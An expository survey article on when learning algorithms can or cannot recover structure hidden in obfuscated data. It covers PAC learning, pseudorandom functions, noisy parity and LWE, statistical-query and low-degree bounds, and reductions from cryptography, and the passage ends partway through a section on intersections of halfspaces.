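# Learning from obfuscated data: when structure can be hidden from a learning algorithm

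## When data contain a pattern that no fast algorithm can find

Learning from obfuscated data means working out a rule from examples after someone has deliberately disguised the rule. It draws on two branches of computer science. Learning theory studies which rules an algorithm can learn from examples, and how much data and computing time that takes. Cryptography studies how to transform information so that outsiders cannot use it. A *learner* is an algorithm that takes examples and outputs a rule for predicting new ones. *Obfuscation* is deliberately transforming data or code to hide its structure while keeping it useful.

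The claim at issue is that a capable enough learner could find the structure in any obfuscated data. It appeals to people partly because of a broader idea, that a very intelligent reasoner would need little evidence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized in his May 2008 essay "That Alien Message". *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* examines his statement there that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, Einstein used evidence better than other physicists did but was still extremely inefficient in an absolute sense. The apple footage isn't deliberately obfuscated, but the reasoning is easily extended to data that are. If people waste most of the information in their data, a better learner should get further with the same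 data, disguised or not.

Disguised data often contain enough information to determine the rule that produced them. Suppose a secret 128-bit key fixes a rule that sorts inputs into zeros and ones, and an observer has ten thousand sorted inputs. For a typical cipher, only one of the more than 10^38 possible keys will fit them all, but finding that key can take computation out of all proportion to the amount of data.

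### Removing information, or leaving it in and making it expensive

The one-time pad hides a message from every observer, however capable, because the encrypted message contains no information about the original. The sender writes the message as a string of bits, draws a random key of the same length, and flips each message bit where the key has a one. With the message 1011 and the key 0110, the observer sees 1101. Each of the sixteen four-bit messages would give 1101 under exactly one key, and all the keys are equally likely, so the observer learns nothing about which message was sent. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (Shannon, 1949) calls a system perfectly secret if each message is exactly as probable after interception as before. It also shows that such a system needs at least as many keys as messages, so a long message needs an equally long key.

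Most ciphers reuse a short key, which leaves information about the message in the ciphertext. In simple substitution, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout the message, this information builds up as the message gets longer. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) gives the example of the three-letter cryptogram XMD, which could stand for "now", "and" or "the". By Shannon's estimate, there are usually still many solutions at fifteen letters, the alternatives run out at about thirty, and at fifty a single message normally has nearly all the probability. Shannon called this crossover the unicity distance and put it at roughly H(K)/D, where H(K) is the logarithm of the number of equally likely keys and D is the redundancy of the language per letter.

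Past that point, only the computation needed to solve the cipher protects the message. Diffie and Hellman called a system unconditionally secure if it withstands an attacker with unlimited computing power, and computationally secure if it withstands attackers only because breaking it would take too much computation. They wrote that a cryptogram from a computationally secure system "contains sufficient information to uniquely determine the plaintext and the key".

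The same two cases arise with labelled data. If a fresh coin toss sets every label, no learner can predict the next one, because the examples carry no information about it. If a short secret key sets the labels, a modest number of examples contains all the information needed to predict the rest, and the question is how much computation a learner needs to extract it. The claim about capable learners is plainly false for the pad and the coin tosses, so any serious dispute concerns keys much shorter than the data.

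### What counts as learning

The standard definition of learning from examples goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*. The modern version, as Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets it out, runs as follows. An unknown function f assigns a label, 0 or 1, to every possible input. The learner does not have f, but it does have a description of the class to which f belongs, such as all the functions that a given cipher computes under its various keys. It receives *examples*, pairs (x, f(x)) whose inputs come independently from some fixed probability distribution D. It outputs a *hypothesis* h, which is its own rule for labelling inputs. The *error* of h is the probability that h mislabels a fresh input from the same distribution:

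error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

For every f in the class, every distribution D, and every choice of two small numbers ε and δ, a *PAC learner* (for "probably approximately correct") must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. The definition allows an error of ε because the sample may miss some rare inputs, and a failure probability of δ because the whole sample may be unrepresentative by chance.

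An *efficient* algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time stays below some fixed power of the size of the input. Servedio also requires the hypothesis to be quick to evaluate. This matters a lot for ciphers, because otherwise a learner could store the examples and output the instruction "search all the keys for one that fits, then apply it", which is very accurate but leaves the whole search to be done when the hypothesis is evaluated.

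In *proper* learning the hypothesis must have the same form as the functions in the class, while *improper* learning allows any form that is quick to evaluate. This difference can decide whether a problem is tractable. For example, a fast proper learner for rules that consist of an OR of three ANDs would also yield a fast way to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that linked points differ, and hardly anyone expects such an algorithm to exist. Yet the same rules can be learned quickly if the hypothesis may be an AND of many small ORs. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning* (Kanade, 2017) shows that allowing a richer form of hypothesis does not always make fast learning possible, if a widely believed cryptographic assumption holds. Improper learning is the fair standard for a very capable learner, which should not fail merely for expressing the rule in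 an unfamiliar form.

Most of this is familiar to cryptographers. Diffie and Hellman had already described codebreaking as the problem of identifying an unknown system from its inputs and outputs, and in 1991 Rivest's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* matched the terms of the two fields. The secret key corresponds to the function the learner is trying to find, the set of possible keys to the class of possible functions, and a collection of messages with their encryptions to a set of examples.

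Hardness in the PAC sense is a weaker condition than an obfuscator needs. A class is not efficiently PAC-learnable if every fast learner fails on at least one function or distribution, even a contrived one. To hide data, an obfuscator needs a randomly drawn key to make the learner fail nearly every time, on ordinary inputs.

### Data that look random

The simplest cryptographic definition that meets that need is the *one-way function*. As Diffie and Hellman defined it, computing f(x) from x is easy, but for almost every output y it is infeasible to find any x that produces y. Their example was a computer that stores f(password) instead of the password. At each login, it applies f to whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored value. If f takes a million instructions to compute and 10^30 to invert, a thief who copies the stored list still cannot log in. Any good cipher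 supplies such a function, which maps each key to the encryption of one fixed message under that key. Inverting this function means finding the key from a single message and its encryption.

A *distinguisher* is an algorithm that receives data from one of two sources and guesses which one by outputting 0 or 1. Its advantage is the gap between its probabilities of outputting 1 on data from each source. Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient distinguisher's advantage shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key length.

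A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. Diffie and Hellman described ciphers that add a generator's output to the message "in imitation of a one-time pad". A 128-bit seed, for example, might yield a pad of a million bits. At most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 strings of that length can arise in this way, so an observer with unlimited time could tell the pad from a truly random one by checking whether any seed produces it. If the generator is good, no efficient test can tell them apart.

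A *pseudorandom function* extends the idea of a pseudorandom generator from strings to functions. A key k selects a function f_k that anyone who holds k can compute quickly. Without k, no efficient algorithm can tell f_k from a truly random function, even if it can choose inputs and see the outputs. A truly random function from 128-bit inputs to single bits would need a table with 2^128 entries, while a pseudorandom one needs only a 128-bit key and a short program. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in *How to Construct Random Functions* (1984) how to build such functions from any one-way function. The same year, Valiant pointed out that if good ciphers exist, some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn.

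Rivest points out that Goldreich and colleagues compared their result to learning physics from experiments and noted that some such problems can be very hard. Unlike the physicist watching the apple, their imaginary physicist sees results that look like coin tosses, even though the law of this world fits on a page and the physicist may run any experiment.

### A 128-bit key

A class of pseudorandom functions with 128-bit keys and 128-bit inputs has at most 2^128 members. How many examples does a learner need to reach an error of 0.01 with a failure probability of 0.01?

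The crudest learner imaginable will do for the answer. It runs through the keys and outputs the first one whose function agrees with every example. This goes wrong only if some function with error above ε happens to agree with all m examples. One such function agrees with a single random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with all m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). Write |H| for the number of candidate functions. The chance that any bad one survives is then at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound in Servedio's survey:

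m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Here ln(2^128) is 88.7 and ln(100) is 4.6, so m is 93.3 divided by 0.01, or about 9,330 examples. At 129 bits each, they take up about 150 kilobytes.

That figure holds for any class of this size, but a pseudorandom function usually needs fewer examples. Each label should eliminate about half of the remaining wrong keys. After 128 labels, roughly one wrong key is left, and after twenty more, the expected number is about one in a million. So about 150 labels will usually identify the right key. This corresponds to the unicity distance in cryptography, which Rivest treats as the closest cryptographic relative of *sample complexity*, the number of examples a learner needs.

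The learner has about 3.4 × 10^38 keys to try. A machine that tested 10^18 keys per second would need about 10^13 years to try them all, several hundred times the age of the universe, and on average it would find the right key halfway through. Even the largest supercomputers would be slower than this, because they perform about 10^18 single arithmetic operations per second and testing a key takes many operations. Doubling the number of examples would halve the error that the formula guarantees, but it would not reduce the number of keys to try.

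But a large number of keys does not by itself make hiding secure, and figures like 10^13 years can mislead. Shannon made a similar estimate for simple substitution. Trying its 26! keys at one per microsecond would take about 3 × 10^12 years, within a factor of four of the figure above. Yet puzzle-solvers break substitution ciphers by hand. Instead of trying whole keys, they test guesses about single letters against letter frequencies and common pairs, and each test eliminates an enormous number of keys. Shannon calculated that 88 tests would be enough if each could halve the remaining keys. Just counting how often each letter appears in a 200-letter cryptogram removes about 12 of the 26 decimal digits of uncertainty about the key.

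The same thing happens in learning theory. A conjunction is an AND of some of the input bits, any of which may be negated. Over 81 input bits there are 3^81 conjunctions, slightly more than 2^128, and the formula gives about 9,360 examples. The learner starts with the AND of all 81 bits and their 81 negations. For each example labeled 1, it removes every item that is false in that example. The remaining conjunction agrees with all the data. This takes at most about 1.5 million elementary checks, a fraction of a second on a laptop.

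So two classes of nearly the same size need nearly the same number of examples, but one can be learned in a moment and the other, as far as anyone knows, takes aeons. The size of the class limits how much data a learner needs, while the learner's running time depends on whether the data let it check a guess piece by piece. The claim about capable learners therefore depends on whether a shortcut exists, since reading the 150 kilobytes more skilfully doesn't shorten the exhaustive search.

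Nobody has proved that an attacker on a pseudorandom function must do anything like a full search of the keys. Servedio explains why a proof is out of reach for now. A key can be checked against the examples quickly. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and even the class of all functions with reasonably small circuits has a fast learner. Every result showing that efficient learners must fail on such a class therefore rests on an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP. The results also concern families of functions in which the key can grow, because "polynomial time" has no meaning for a key of one fixed length. In practice, designers rely on this growth because each extra bit of key doubles the work of an exhaustive search but barely increases the work for the key's owner.

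### Detection, prediction and recovery

"Seeing through" a disguise can mean three things. *Detection*, the task of a distinguisher, is telling whether labels come from a key or from coin tosses, and so whether there is any structure at all. *Prediction* is labelling new inputs correctly, as PAC learning requires. *Recovery* is finding the key itself, or another key that gives the same function.

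A learner that recovers the key can label any input, so it can also predict. A learner that predicts can also detect structure, by testing whether its hypothesis does better than random guessing on a few hundred fresh examples. Neither converse holds in general. Suppose the label is 1 whenever the first input bit is 1, and is otherwise the output of a pseudorandom function. On random inputs about three quarters of the labels are ones, so simple counting detects the structure. A learner will soon label the half of the inputs that begin with 1 perfectly, but it can only guess on the other half, so its error stays near 25 per cent and it still cannot recover the key.

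A learner can also predict labels without recovering the key. An improper learner may output a rule that labels inputs almost perfectly but from which nobody can read off the key. If some bits of the key don't affect the labels, no amount of data will reveal them, and a learner doesn't need them.

Which of these goals matters depends on who is attacking and why. Rivest observed that a practical codebreaker usually wants the key, because the functions in a typical cipher cannot be approximated well, whereas theoretical definitions of security rule out even approximate inference. Pseudorandomness is stricter still, since it rules out detection, and therefore prediction and recovery too. A guarantee only that nobody will find the key does not rule out a learner that labels nearly every input correctly without it.

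## Algorithms that recover hidden structure, and families of algorithms that cannot

A hidden function can look random and still be quick to learn. A *parity* has a secret set of positions among the input bits, and its label is 1 when the number of ones in those positions is odd. On 100 bits there are 2^100 possible secrets, about 1.3 × 10^30. For a typical secret, half of the labels on random inputs are ones, and someone who knew all but one of the secret positions could still only guess the labels. Yet a learner can find the secret in well under a second.

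The weakness is that adding two inputs bitwise modulo 2 also adds their labels. If the secret is written as a string s with ones at the secret positions, the label of an input x is the sum of the products s_i x_i modulo 2, which gives a linear equation in the unknown bits of s. On three bits, if 101 and 001 both have label 1, their sum 100 must have label 0, so the first position is not in the secret set. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, does this systematically. It picks an equation that contains the first unknown, adds it to every other equation containing that unknown, and then repeats this for the next unknown. For 110 examples of 100 bits, this takes about a million single-bit operations.

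Given 110 random examples, elimination returns the right secret with probability above 0.999. As with the 128-bit key, each label eliminates about half of the remaining wrong secrets. There are fewer than 2^100 wrong secrets at the start, so the chance that any survives all 110 labels is below 2^−10, or about 0.00098.

Elimination can also recover any polynomial of low degree modulo 2. Servedio describes how to do this by treating each product of input bits as a new variable. A quadratic formula in 100 bits has 5,051 possible terms, so the system of equations is still small. Replacing a parity with a secret quadratic formula would therefore add very little protection.

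### Juntas, decision trees and shallow circuits

A *k-junta* is a function that depends on only k of its N input bits, by any rule. The simplest way to learn one is to check every set of k positions for two examples that match on those positions but have different labels. If a set has no such pair, the learner outputs a table of the label for each pattern. This search takes N^O(k) time. With 1,000 input bits, it is easy for k = 3, where there are 166 million sets, but infeasible for k = 10, where there are 2.6 × 10^23. For uniformly random inputs, Servedio reports an algorithm by Gregory Valiant that takes about N^(0.6k) time. For arbitrary inputs, nobody has clearly beaten the simple search, and *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) gives cryptographic reasons to think that nobody will beat it by much. The difficulty is that the rule may behave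 like a parity on the relevant bits, in which case no relevant bit is correlated with the label on its own and the learner cannot pick them out one at a time.

Decision trees are a richer class. A tree tests one input bit, follows a branch according to the result, and repeats until it reaches a leaf that holds the label. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler found in 1989 that the right measure of difficulty is the tree's *rank*. A leaf has rank 0. A node whose two subtrees differ in rank takes the larger rank, and a node whose subtrees have equal rank takes that rank plus one. A tree of rank r therefore has at least 2^r leaves, so a tree with s leaves has rank at most log₂ s.

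Their algorithm relies on the fact that in a tree of rank r, at least one of the root's two subtrees has rank r − 1 or less. It tries each input bit as the root, splits the examples by that bit, and looks for a tree of rank r − 1 that fits one of the halves. When it finds one, it keeps it and looks for a tree of rank r on the other half. It never has to revisit that choice, because if some tree of rank r fits all the examples, the same tree fits any subset of them. On n input bits, the algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, n^O(log s). Even for 100 bits and 1,000 leaves, where the rank is at most 9, the upper bound is about 10^36 steps per example.

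In 1989, Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan introduced a method for learning circuits by estimating averages. When bits are written as +1 or −1, a parity is a product of some of the bits, and any function of the bits is a weighted sum of parities. For example, the majority of three bits a, b and c is ½a + ½b + ½c − ½abc. The weight of each parity equals the average product of that parity and the label, which a learner can estimate from examples. The learner estimates the weights of all parities on small sets of bits, ignores the rest, and predicts the sign of the resulting sum. For the majority function, the three single-bit terms alone always give the right sign.

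The method works whenever the small sets carry nearly all the weight. Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved that this holds for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with polynomial size and a fixed number of layers, where "small" means a size of up to a fixed power of log n. Such circuits can therefore be learned in quasi-polynomial time, but the proof requires uniformly random inputs. For arbitrary inputs, Servedio knows of no subexponential algorithm even for circuits with three layers. The method also fails completely on a parity of many bits, because all of the parity's weight lies on one large set.

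### Flipping some of the labels

Parities become much harder to learn when some labels are wrong. In *learning parity with noise* (LPN), noise flips each label independently with some fixed probability. The data still determine the secret. If the probability is one quarter, each label carries about 0.19 bits of information, so a 100-bit secret needs at least 530 examples. A learner with unlimited time needs few more than that, because it can choose the parity that disagrees with the fewest labels.

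Elimination fails because adding examples also adds their errors. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, give the exact rate. If each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is right with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s.

Elimination typically adds together about 50 examples to isolate one bit of a 100-bit secret. At a noise rate of one quarter, the resulting value is correct with probability only 2^−51 above one half, so recovering the bit reliably would take roughly as many repetitions as there are possible secrets. A learner could instead draw batches of 100 examples until one has no wrong labels. Each batch has about a 3 in 10^13 chance of this, which is feasible at this size, but every extra bit in the secret multiplies the work by about 4/3. A learner that can choose its own inputs has a far easier task.

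*Learning with errors* (LWE) is the same idea with larger numbers. The secret is a list of n numbers modulo q. Each example consists of a random list a and a number b. The number b is the sum of the products of matching entries of a and the secret, plus a small error, all modulo q. Suppose q = 17 and the secret is (3, 5). For a = (4, 9), the products are 12 and 45, which sum to 57, or 6 modulo 17. With an error of 1, the learner receives b = 7.

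If errors can only be −1, 0 or 1, this one example leaves 51 of the 289 possible secrets, and five examples usually leave only the right one. A learner can check every secret at this size, but not at realistic sizes. Elimination fails too, as it does for LPN, because it enlarges the errors. Multiplying this equation by 8 to cancel an unknown turns the error of 1 into 8, about as far from zero as a number modulo 17 can be. In the version of LWE that Vardi uses, q is n² and the errors grow only like the square root of n. For n = 512, q is 262,144 and the learner gets 10,258 equations. It only has to distinguish such equations from ones in which b is random.

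### Adding examples in blocks

Blum and colleagues found a way to learn noisy parities faster than trying every possible secret. Errors build up as more examples are added together, so they looked for sums of only a few examples. This required an enormous number of examples to choose from.

Suppose the secret has 100 bits. The learner draws 4 × 2^25 examples, about 134 million, and cuts each input into four blocks of 25 bits. It then groups the examples by the last block of their inputs. This block has only 2^25 possible values, so many examples share the same one. Within each group, the learner picks one example, adds it to each of the others, and discards it. The last block of every remaining input is now zero, because two equal blocks cancel. Each remaining example is the sum of two old ones, and the learner has discarded at most 2^25 examples, one per group.

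The learner does the same with the third block and then the second. At least 2^25 examples remain, and all their ones are in the first block, which has only 2^25 possible patterns. With probability about 0.63, at least one of these examples has the input 1000…0. The correct label for that input is the first bit of the secret. The learner computes the label by adding only eight of the original examples, so at a noise rate of one quarter, it is correct with probability 0.502.

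That is a poor guess, but the learner can repeat the procedure with new data and take a majority vote. About 1.2 million votes bring the chance of error below one in ten thousand. The learner can then rotate the inputs and recover the other bits in the same way. If no data is reused, the attack needs on the order of 10^16 examples, compared with 10^30 candidate secrets.

With more blocks, each block is shorter and the learner needs less data per round, but the number of examples in each sum doubles with every extra block. Blum and colleagues balanced these effects by using about ½ log n blocks, which gives a running time of 2^O(n/log n). They called this "slightly sub-exponential", and according to Servedio it is still the best known for a fixed noise rate. They also noted that much shorter sums exist in the data, and that a fast way of finding sums close to the shortest would cut the time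 to 2^O(√n).

### Learners that only use averages

Most learning algorithms compute averages over the data, such as how often the label is 1 when the first two bits are equal, and never add particular examples together. Michael Kearns based the *statistical query* model on this observation. The learner submits a tolerance τ and a function of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1. It receives the function's average over the whole distribution, accurate to within τ. Roughly 1/τ² examples are enough to estimate the average this accurately. Statistical query algorithms cope well with flipped labels, because a learner can correct an average for a known noise rate. Kearns showed that most learning algorithms of the time had versions that used only statistical queries.

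A short proof shows that these learners fail on parities, without any assumption about P and NP. Bits and labels are again +1 or −1, and the inputs are uniformly random. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) shows that any query splits into a part that doesn't involve the label and a correlation. Only the correlation depends on the hidden function f. It is the average of h(x)f(x), where h is some function of the input with values between −1 and 1.

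Any two different parities have zero correlation, so they behave like perpendicular axes. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squares of h's correlations with all 2^100 parities add up to the average of h², which is at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.001, zero is an acceptable answer for every parity except those whose correlation with h exceeds 0.001 in absolute value. The square of such a correlation exceeds 10^−6, so there are at most a million such parities.

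So each query can rule out at most 10^6 of the 2^100 parities, and eliminating them all takes about 10^24 queries. Reyzin's general bound, (dτ² − 1)/2 queries for a class with d nearly uncorrelated functions, gives about half that. The argument also holds when the secret is chosen at random, as obfuscation requires. After 10^20 queries, the chance that any answer had to differ from zero is still below one in ten thousand.

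All this is true even of the noise-free parity that elimination solves from 110 examples. The bound applies to learners restricted to averages, so it doesn't measure how hard the secret is to find by other means. Other methods can still be faster when there is noise. Blum and colleagues pointed out that if a parity involves only roughly the first log n × log log n of its n input bits, their block method finds it in polynomial time despite the noise, while learners that use only statistical queries need more than polynomial time.

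The bound explains some of the running times above. Polynomial-size decision trees can compute any parity on log n of the n bits, and Reyzin notes that there are about n^(log n) such parities, all uncorrelated. A statistical query learner therefore cannot learn these trees in polynomial time, and any algorithm much faster than Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's would have to work outside the statistical query model.

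### Does the bound apply to gradient descent?

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight according to an average over a batch of examples. Each entry of each gradient looks like a statistical query. If the bound applied at a tolerance of 0.001, even a network with a trillion weights would need about a trillion training steps to learn a 100-bit parity.

Whether it applies depends on batch size and numerical precision, according to Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*. Let b be the number of examples in a batch and ρ the precision of the gradients, with every entry kept between −1 and 1. If b is well above log(n)/ρ², gradient descent on a network of polynomial size, run for polynomially many steps, can learn nothing that statistical queries cannot. If b is below 1/(8ρ), gradient descent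 can imitate any learner that works from examples, including elimination. This is because a single example shifts a batch average by about 1/b, so when the precision is finer than that, the average still contains details of individual examples.

The statistical query bound often doesn't apply to ordinary training. Single-precision arithmetic resolves steps of about 2^−23 near 1, so the threshold 1/(8ρ) is about a million examples, and most batches are smaller than that. At a precision of 1/256, close to that of a common 16-bit format, the threshold is 32 examples. The statistical query bound then applies only somewhere above several hundred thousand examples, and the theory doesn't cover batch sizes in between.

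Abbe and colleagues designed their networks so that the training steps carry out the chosen algorithm. That such a network can imitate elimination doesn't mean an ordinary one will do so by chance. Their result shows that the 10^24 figure doesn't prove a network will fail on parities, but it gives no reason to expect an ordinary network to succeed. Whether one does is a question for experiments.

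### Predicting hardness with low-degree polynomials

Researchers also study hidden structure in a single large object, such as a network. The standard example is the *planted clique*. Each pair of n points is joined with probability one half, and then k randomly chosen points are all joined to each other. The algorithm's task is to distinguish the result from a purely random network. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, gives two thresholds. The clique can be detected in principle once k exceeds about 2 log n, because random networks contain no cliques that large, but all known polynomial-time algorithms need k to be at least around √n.

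With 10,000 points, the thresholds are about 27 and 100. The simplest test is to count the connections. A random network has about 25 million, with a standard deviation of 3,535. A clique of 300 points adds about 22,400, more than six standard deviations, so the test can detect it. A clique of 30 adds only about 220, too few to detect from the total.

The count is a polynomial of degree 1 in the variables that record which pairs are joined. Counting triangles takes degree 3. The *low-degree advantage* measures how well the best polynomial f of degree at most D separates planted data P from random data Q:

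Adv = max over f of (E_P[f] − E_Q[f]) / √Var_Q[f].

The advantage is the shift in the average divided by the usual variation, as in the counting example. If it stays bounded as n grows, even for polynomials of degree somewhat above log n, researchers take that as a sign that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect the structure. For the planted clique, this prediction matches the √n barrier.

The method became popular because researchers could often calculate the advantage, and because its predictions agreed with the best known algorithms on many problems. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins proposed a precise conjecture that would have made the test a general guide to what efficient algorithms can do. In his survey, Wein defends the method but cautions against overconfidence in its predictions.

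### Where the predictions failed

Noise-free parity was an exception from the start, because Gaussian elimination solves it even though low-degree polynomials have no advantage on it. Researchers tended to discount this exception because elimination fails when even a small share of the labels are wrong, and because Hopkins's conjecture covers only problems with added noise.

*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a different kind of exception. Each data point is a list of d numbers. Its coordinate in one hidden direction is exactly +1 or −1, and in every perpendicular direction it is Gaussian noise. Low-degree bounds suggested that a fast algorithm needs about d² points to find the hidden direction, the best known algorithm needed that many, and researchers believed that this was the limit. The paper gives a fast algorithm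 that needs only d + 1 points, or 101 instead of about 10,000 when d = 100, and no algorithm can succeed with d − 1.

With d + 1 points in d dimensions, some weighted sum of the points is zero, and the same weights must give zero when applied to the hidden signs. The learner can compute the weights, and must then find small whole numbers that satisfy the equation. The 1982 LLL algorithm, named after Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, is good at this. It finds short vectors in a *lattice*, the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. Like elimination, it needs exact data. It fails if the ±1 values have noise that shrinks only like a power of 1/d, and a standard assumption about lattices implies that a closely related noisy problem is hard for every efficient algorithm.

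Low-degree predictions can also fail when there is real noise, as Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues showed in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025). They hid the values of a secret polynomial in the connections of a network, shuffled the points, and replaced a fixed share of the connections with random ones. Any reasonably small set of connections then looks perfectly random, so the low-degree advantage is zero up to a degree close to n. Under the conjecture, detection should take nearly exponential time, but an algorithm from the theory of error-correcting codes does it in time n^O(log n).

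That was still more than polynomial time, so it left open the polynomial-time form of the conjecture, which matters most for efficient algorithms. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproved that form too, with a test that takes no longer than reading the input. The test picks about log n reference points and records how each of √n other points connects to them. It extends each record with products of its bits, as elimination does to recover quadratic formulas, and then uses elimination to check whether any of the extended records add up to zero. In a random network they almost never do. In Mao's hidden structure, the records come from polynomials of low degree, so the extended records lie in a space too small for them all to be independent. If the noise rate is small enough, enough records are free of errors for the test to work.

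After GPT 5.4 replied that an earlier approach could not work, Mao worked out the construction in several rounds of discussion with GPT 5.6. GPT 6 then helped reduce the running time.

Both of these structures are artificial, but *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives reason to doubt that natural problems are safer. In its simplest example, a small fraction of the data points sit exactly at zero and the rest are spread out. With 10,000 dimensions, one point in a hundred at zero, and about 900 points, a learner can expect to find around nine zeros just by looking for them. Moving the points slightly does not hide them. Yet low-degree polynomials get only a bounded advantage, even at degrees far above the level used to classify the problem as hard. Such polynomials are good at detecting unusually large values but poor at detecting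 that many points lie unusually close together. Strictly speaking, the example falls outside Hopkins's conjecture because the coordinates of the random data are not independent, but researchers routinely apply the method to problems like this one.

The low-degree method remains useful for finding where familiar algorithms stop working. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture could exclude algebraic structure that an algorithm can still detect through noise, but nobody has yet found a natural condition that does this. In practice, an attacker trying to recover hidden data can use any algorithm. A proof that statistical queries or low-degree polynomials fail rules out a large share of the usual methods, but it does not rule out elimination, lattice reduction, decoding, or methods not yet discovered.

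## Proofs that learning a hidden function would break encryption

A proof that a function can't be learned efficiently has to rule out every efficient algorithm, including elimination, lattice reduction and methods nobody has thought of yet. Nobody can do that without an assumption, but cryptographers can give a *reduction*, a procedure that turns any efficient algorithm for learning the function into an efficient one for breaking an encryption scheme. If no efficient algorithm can break the scheme, then none can learn the function.

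### From a learner to a distinguisher

Suppose an efficient learner for a pseudorandom function f_k with 128-bit keys and inputs needs 10,000 random examples to find a rule with an error of 10 per cent. A distinguisher is given a black box that computes either f_k, for a random key k, or a truly random function. It queries the box on 10,000 random inputs and passes the labelled examples to the learner, which returns a rule h. It then queries the box on 100 fresh random inputs and outputs 1 if h agrees with the box on at least 75 of them.

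If the box holds f_k, h and the box agree about 90 times, and the chance of fewer than 75 agreements is about four in a million. If the box holds a random function, its labels on fresh inputs are random bits independent of h, so the two agree about 50 times, and the chance of 75 or more agreements is about three in ten million. (With 2^128 possible inputs, a fresh input practically never repeats one from the training data.) The distinguisher's advantage is therefore close to 1, or close to 0.9 if the learner finds a good rule only nine times in ten. By definition, a pseudorandom function has no such distinguisher, so the learner cannot exist.

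The distinguisher only runs h 100 times and doesn't use its internal form, so the argument covers improper learners, as long as their rules are quick to evaluate. The distinguisher takes little longer than the learner, so if telling f_k from a random function takes 2^100 steps, learning f_k takes nearly as many. The argument would hold even if h were right only 51 per cent of the time, because 200,000 test inputs would reliably separate it from guessing.

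This is also the kind of hardness an obfuscator needs, because the key is random and the inputs are ordinary random strings. Alan Turing had the idea long before anyone formally defined it. The survey *Pseudorandom Functions* (Bogdanov and Rosen, 2017) opens with his description of a small program on a Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one.

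The reduction is less informative about simple rules. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali built f_k from a generator that doubles its seed from 128 bits to 256. The first input bit selects the left or right half of the output, which becomes the next seed. The second input bit selects a half of the next output, and so on for 128 rounds. The label is the first bit of the last half selected. This computation is long compared with a decision tree or a short formula. The reduction therefore shows that some efficient computations are unlearnable, but the rules people usually try to learn are far simpler.

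### Making examples with a public key

Kearns and Valiant found much simpler functions by starting from public-key encryption in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994). Alice publishes a key that lets anyone encrypt messages to her, and keeps a private key that decrypts them. An eavesdropper, Eve, can therefore make her own training data by encrypting messages of her choice and using each ciphertext as an input and its message as the label. She can make as many of these examples of the decryption function as she likes without intercepting anything. If she could learn the function from them, she could read messages sent to Alice. So if the scheme is secure, no class that contains its decryption functions has an efficient learner.

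The remaining task is to find a scheme whose decryption is as simple as possible. Kearns and Valiant used RSA, among other schemes. Alice multiplies two secret primes to get N, and publishes N and an exponent e. Encryption turns a message x into x^e modulo N, and a private exponent d reverses this. With primes 3 and 11, N is 33, and e = 3 and d = 7 work as a pair. The message 5 becomes 5^3 = 125, which is 26 modulo 33. The label records whether the message is odd, so Eve's example is the input 26 with the label 1. Alexi and colleagues proved in 1988 that anyone who can guess this label noticeably better than chance can recover whole messages.

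Decrypting 26 means computing 26^7 modulo 33, which takes several multiplications in sequence. Kearns and Valiant simplified this by moving part of the work into the input. Eve writes down 26 followed by its repeated squares modulo 33, which are 16, 25, 31, 4 and so on. She can compute these from the ciphertext alone, so they don't help her. The private key now determines which numbers on the list to multiply. Because the key is 7, which is 1 + 2 + 4, decryption only has to multiply the first three, which gives 5 modulo 33, and check whether the result is odd.

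A Boolean formula of polynomial size can do that, and so can a circuit of threshold gates with a fixed number of layers, which Kearns and Valiant describe as a simplified neural network. They extend the result to finite automata, which read their input once from left to right and store only their current state, one of a limited number. An efficient learner for any of these classes could be used to invert RSA, even if its rules were only slightly better than guessing.

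This simplicity limits the result. Eve's inputs are lists of repeated squares, which make up a tiny share of all strings of that length, so the theorem only rules out a learner that works for every distribution of inputs. A learner that works on uniformly random strings could still exist. An obfuscator who relied on this theorem would have to publish data in the same format as Eve's inputs.

### Decryption as an intersection of halfspaces

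A *halfspace* is a rule that gives each input bit a weight, adds up the weights of the bits that are 1, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. Efficient algorithms can learn a single halfspace. An *intersection* of halfspaces outputs 1 only if all of them do. Klivans and Sherstov showed in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* that such intersections can decrypt an encryption scheme that Oded Regev built from LWE.

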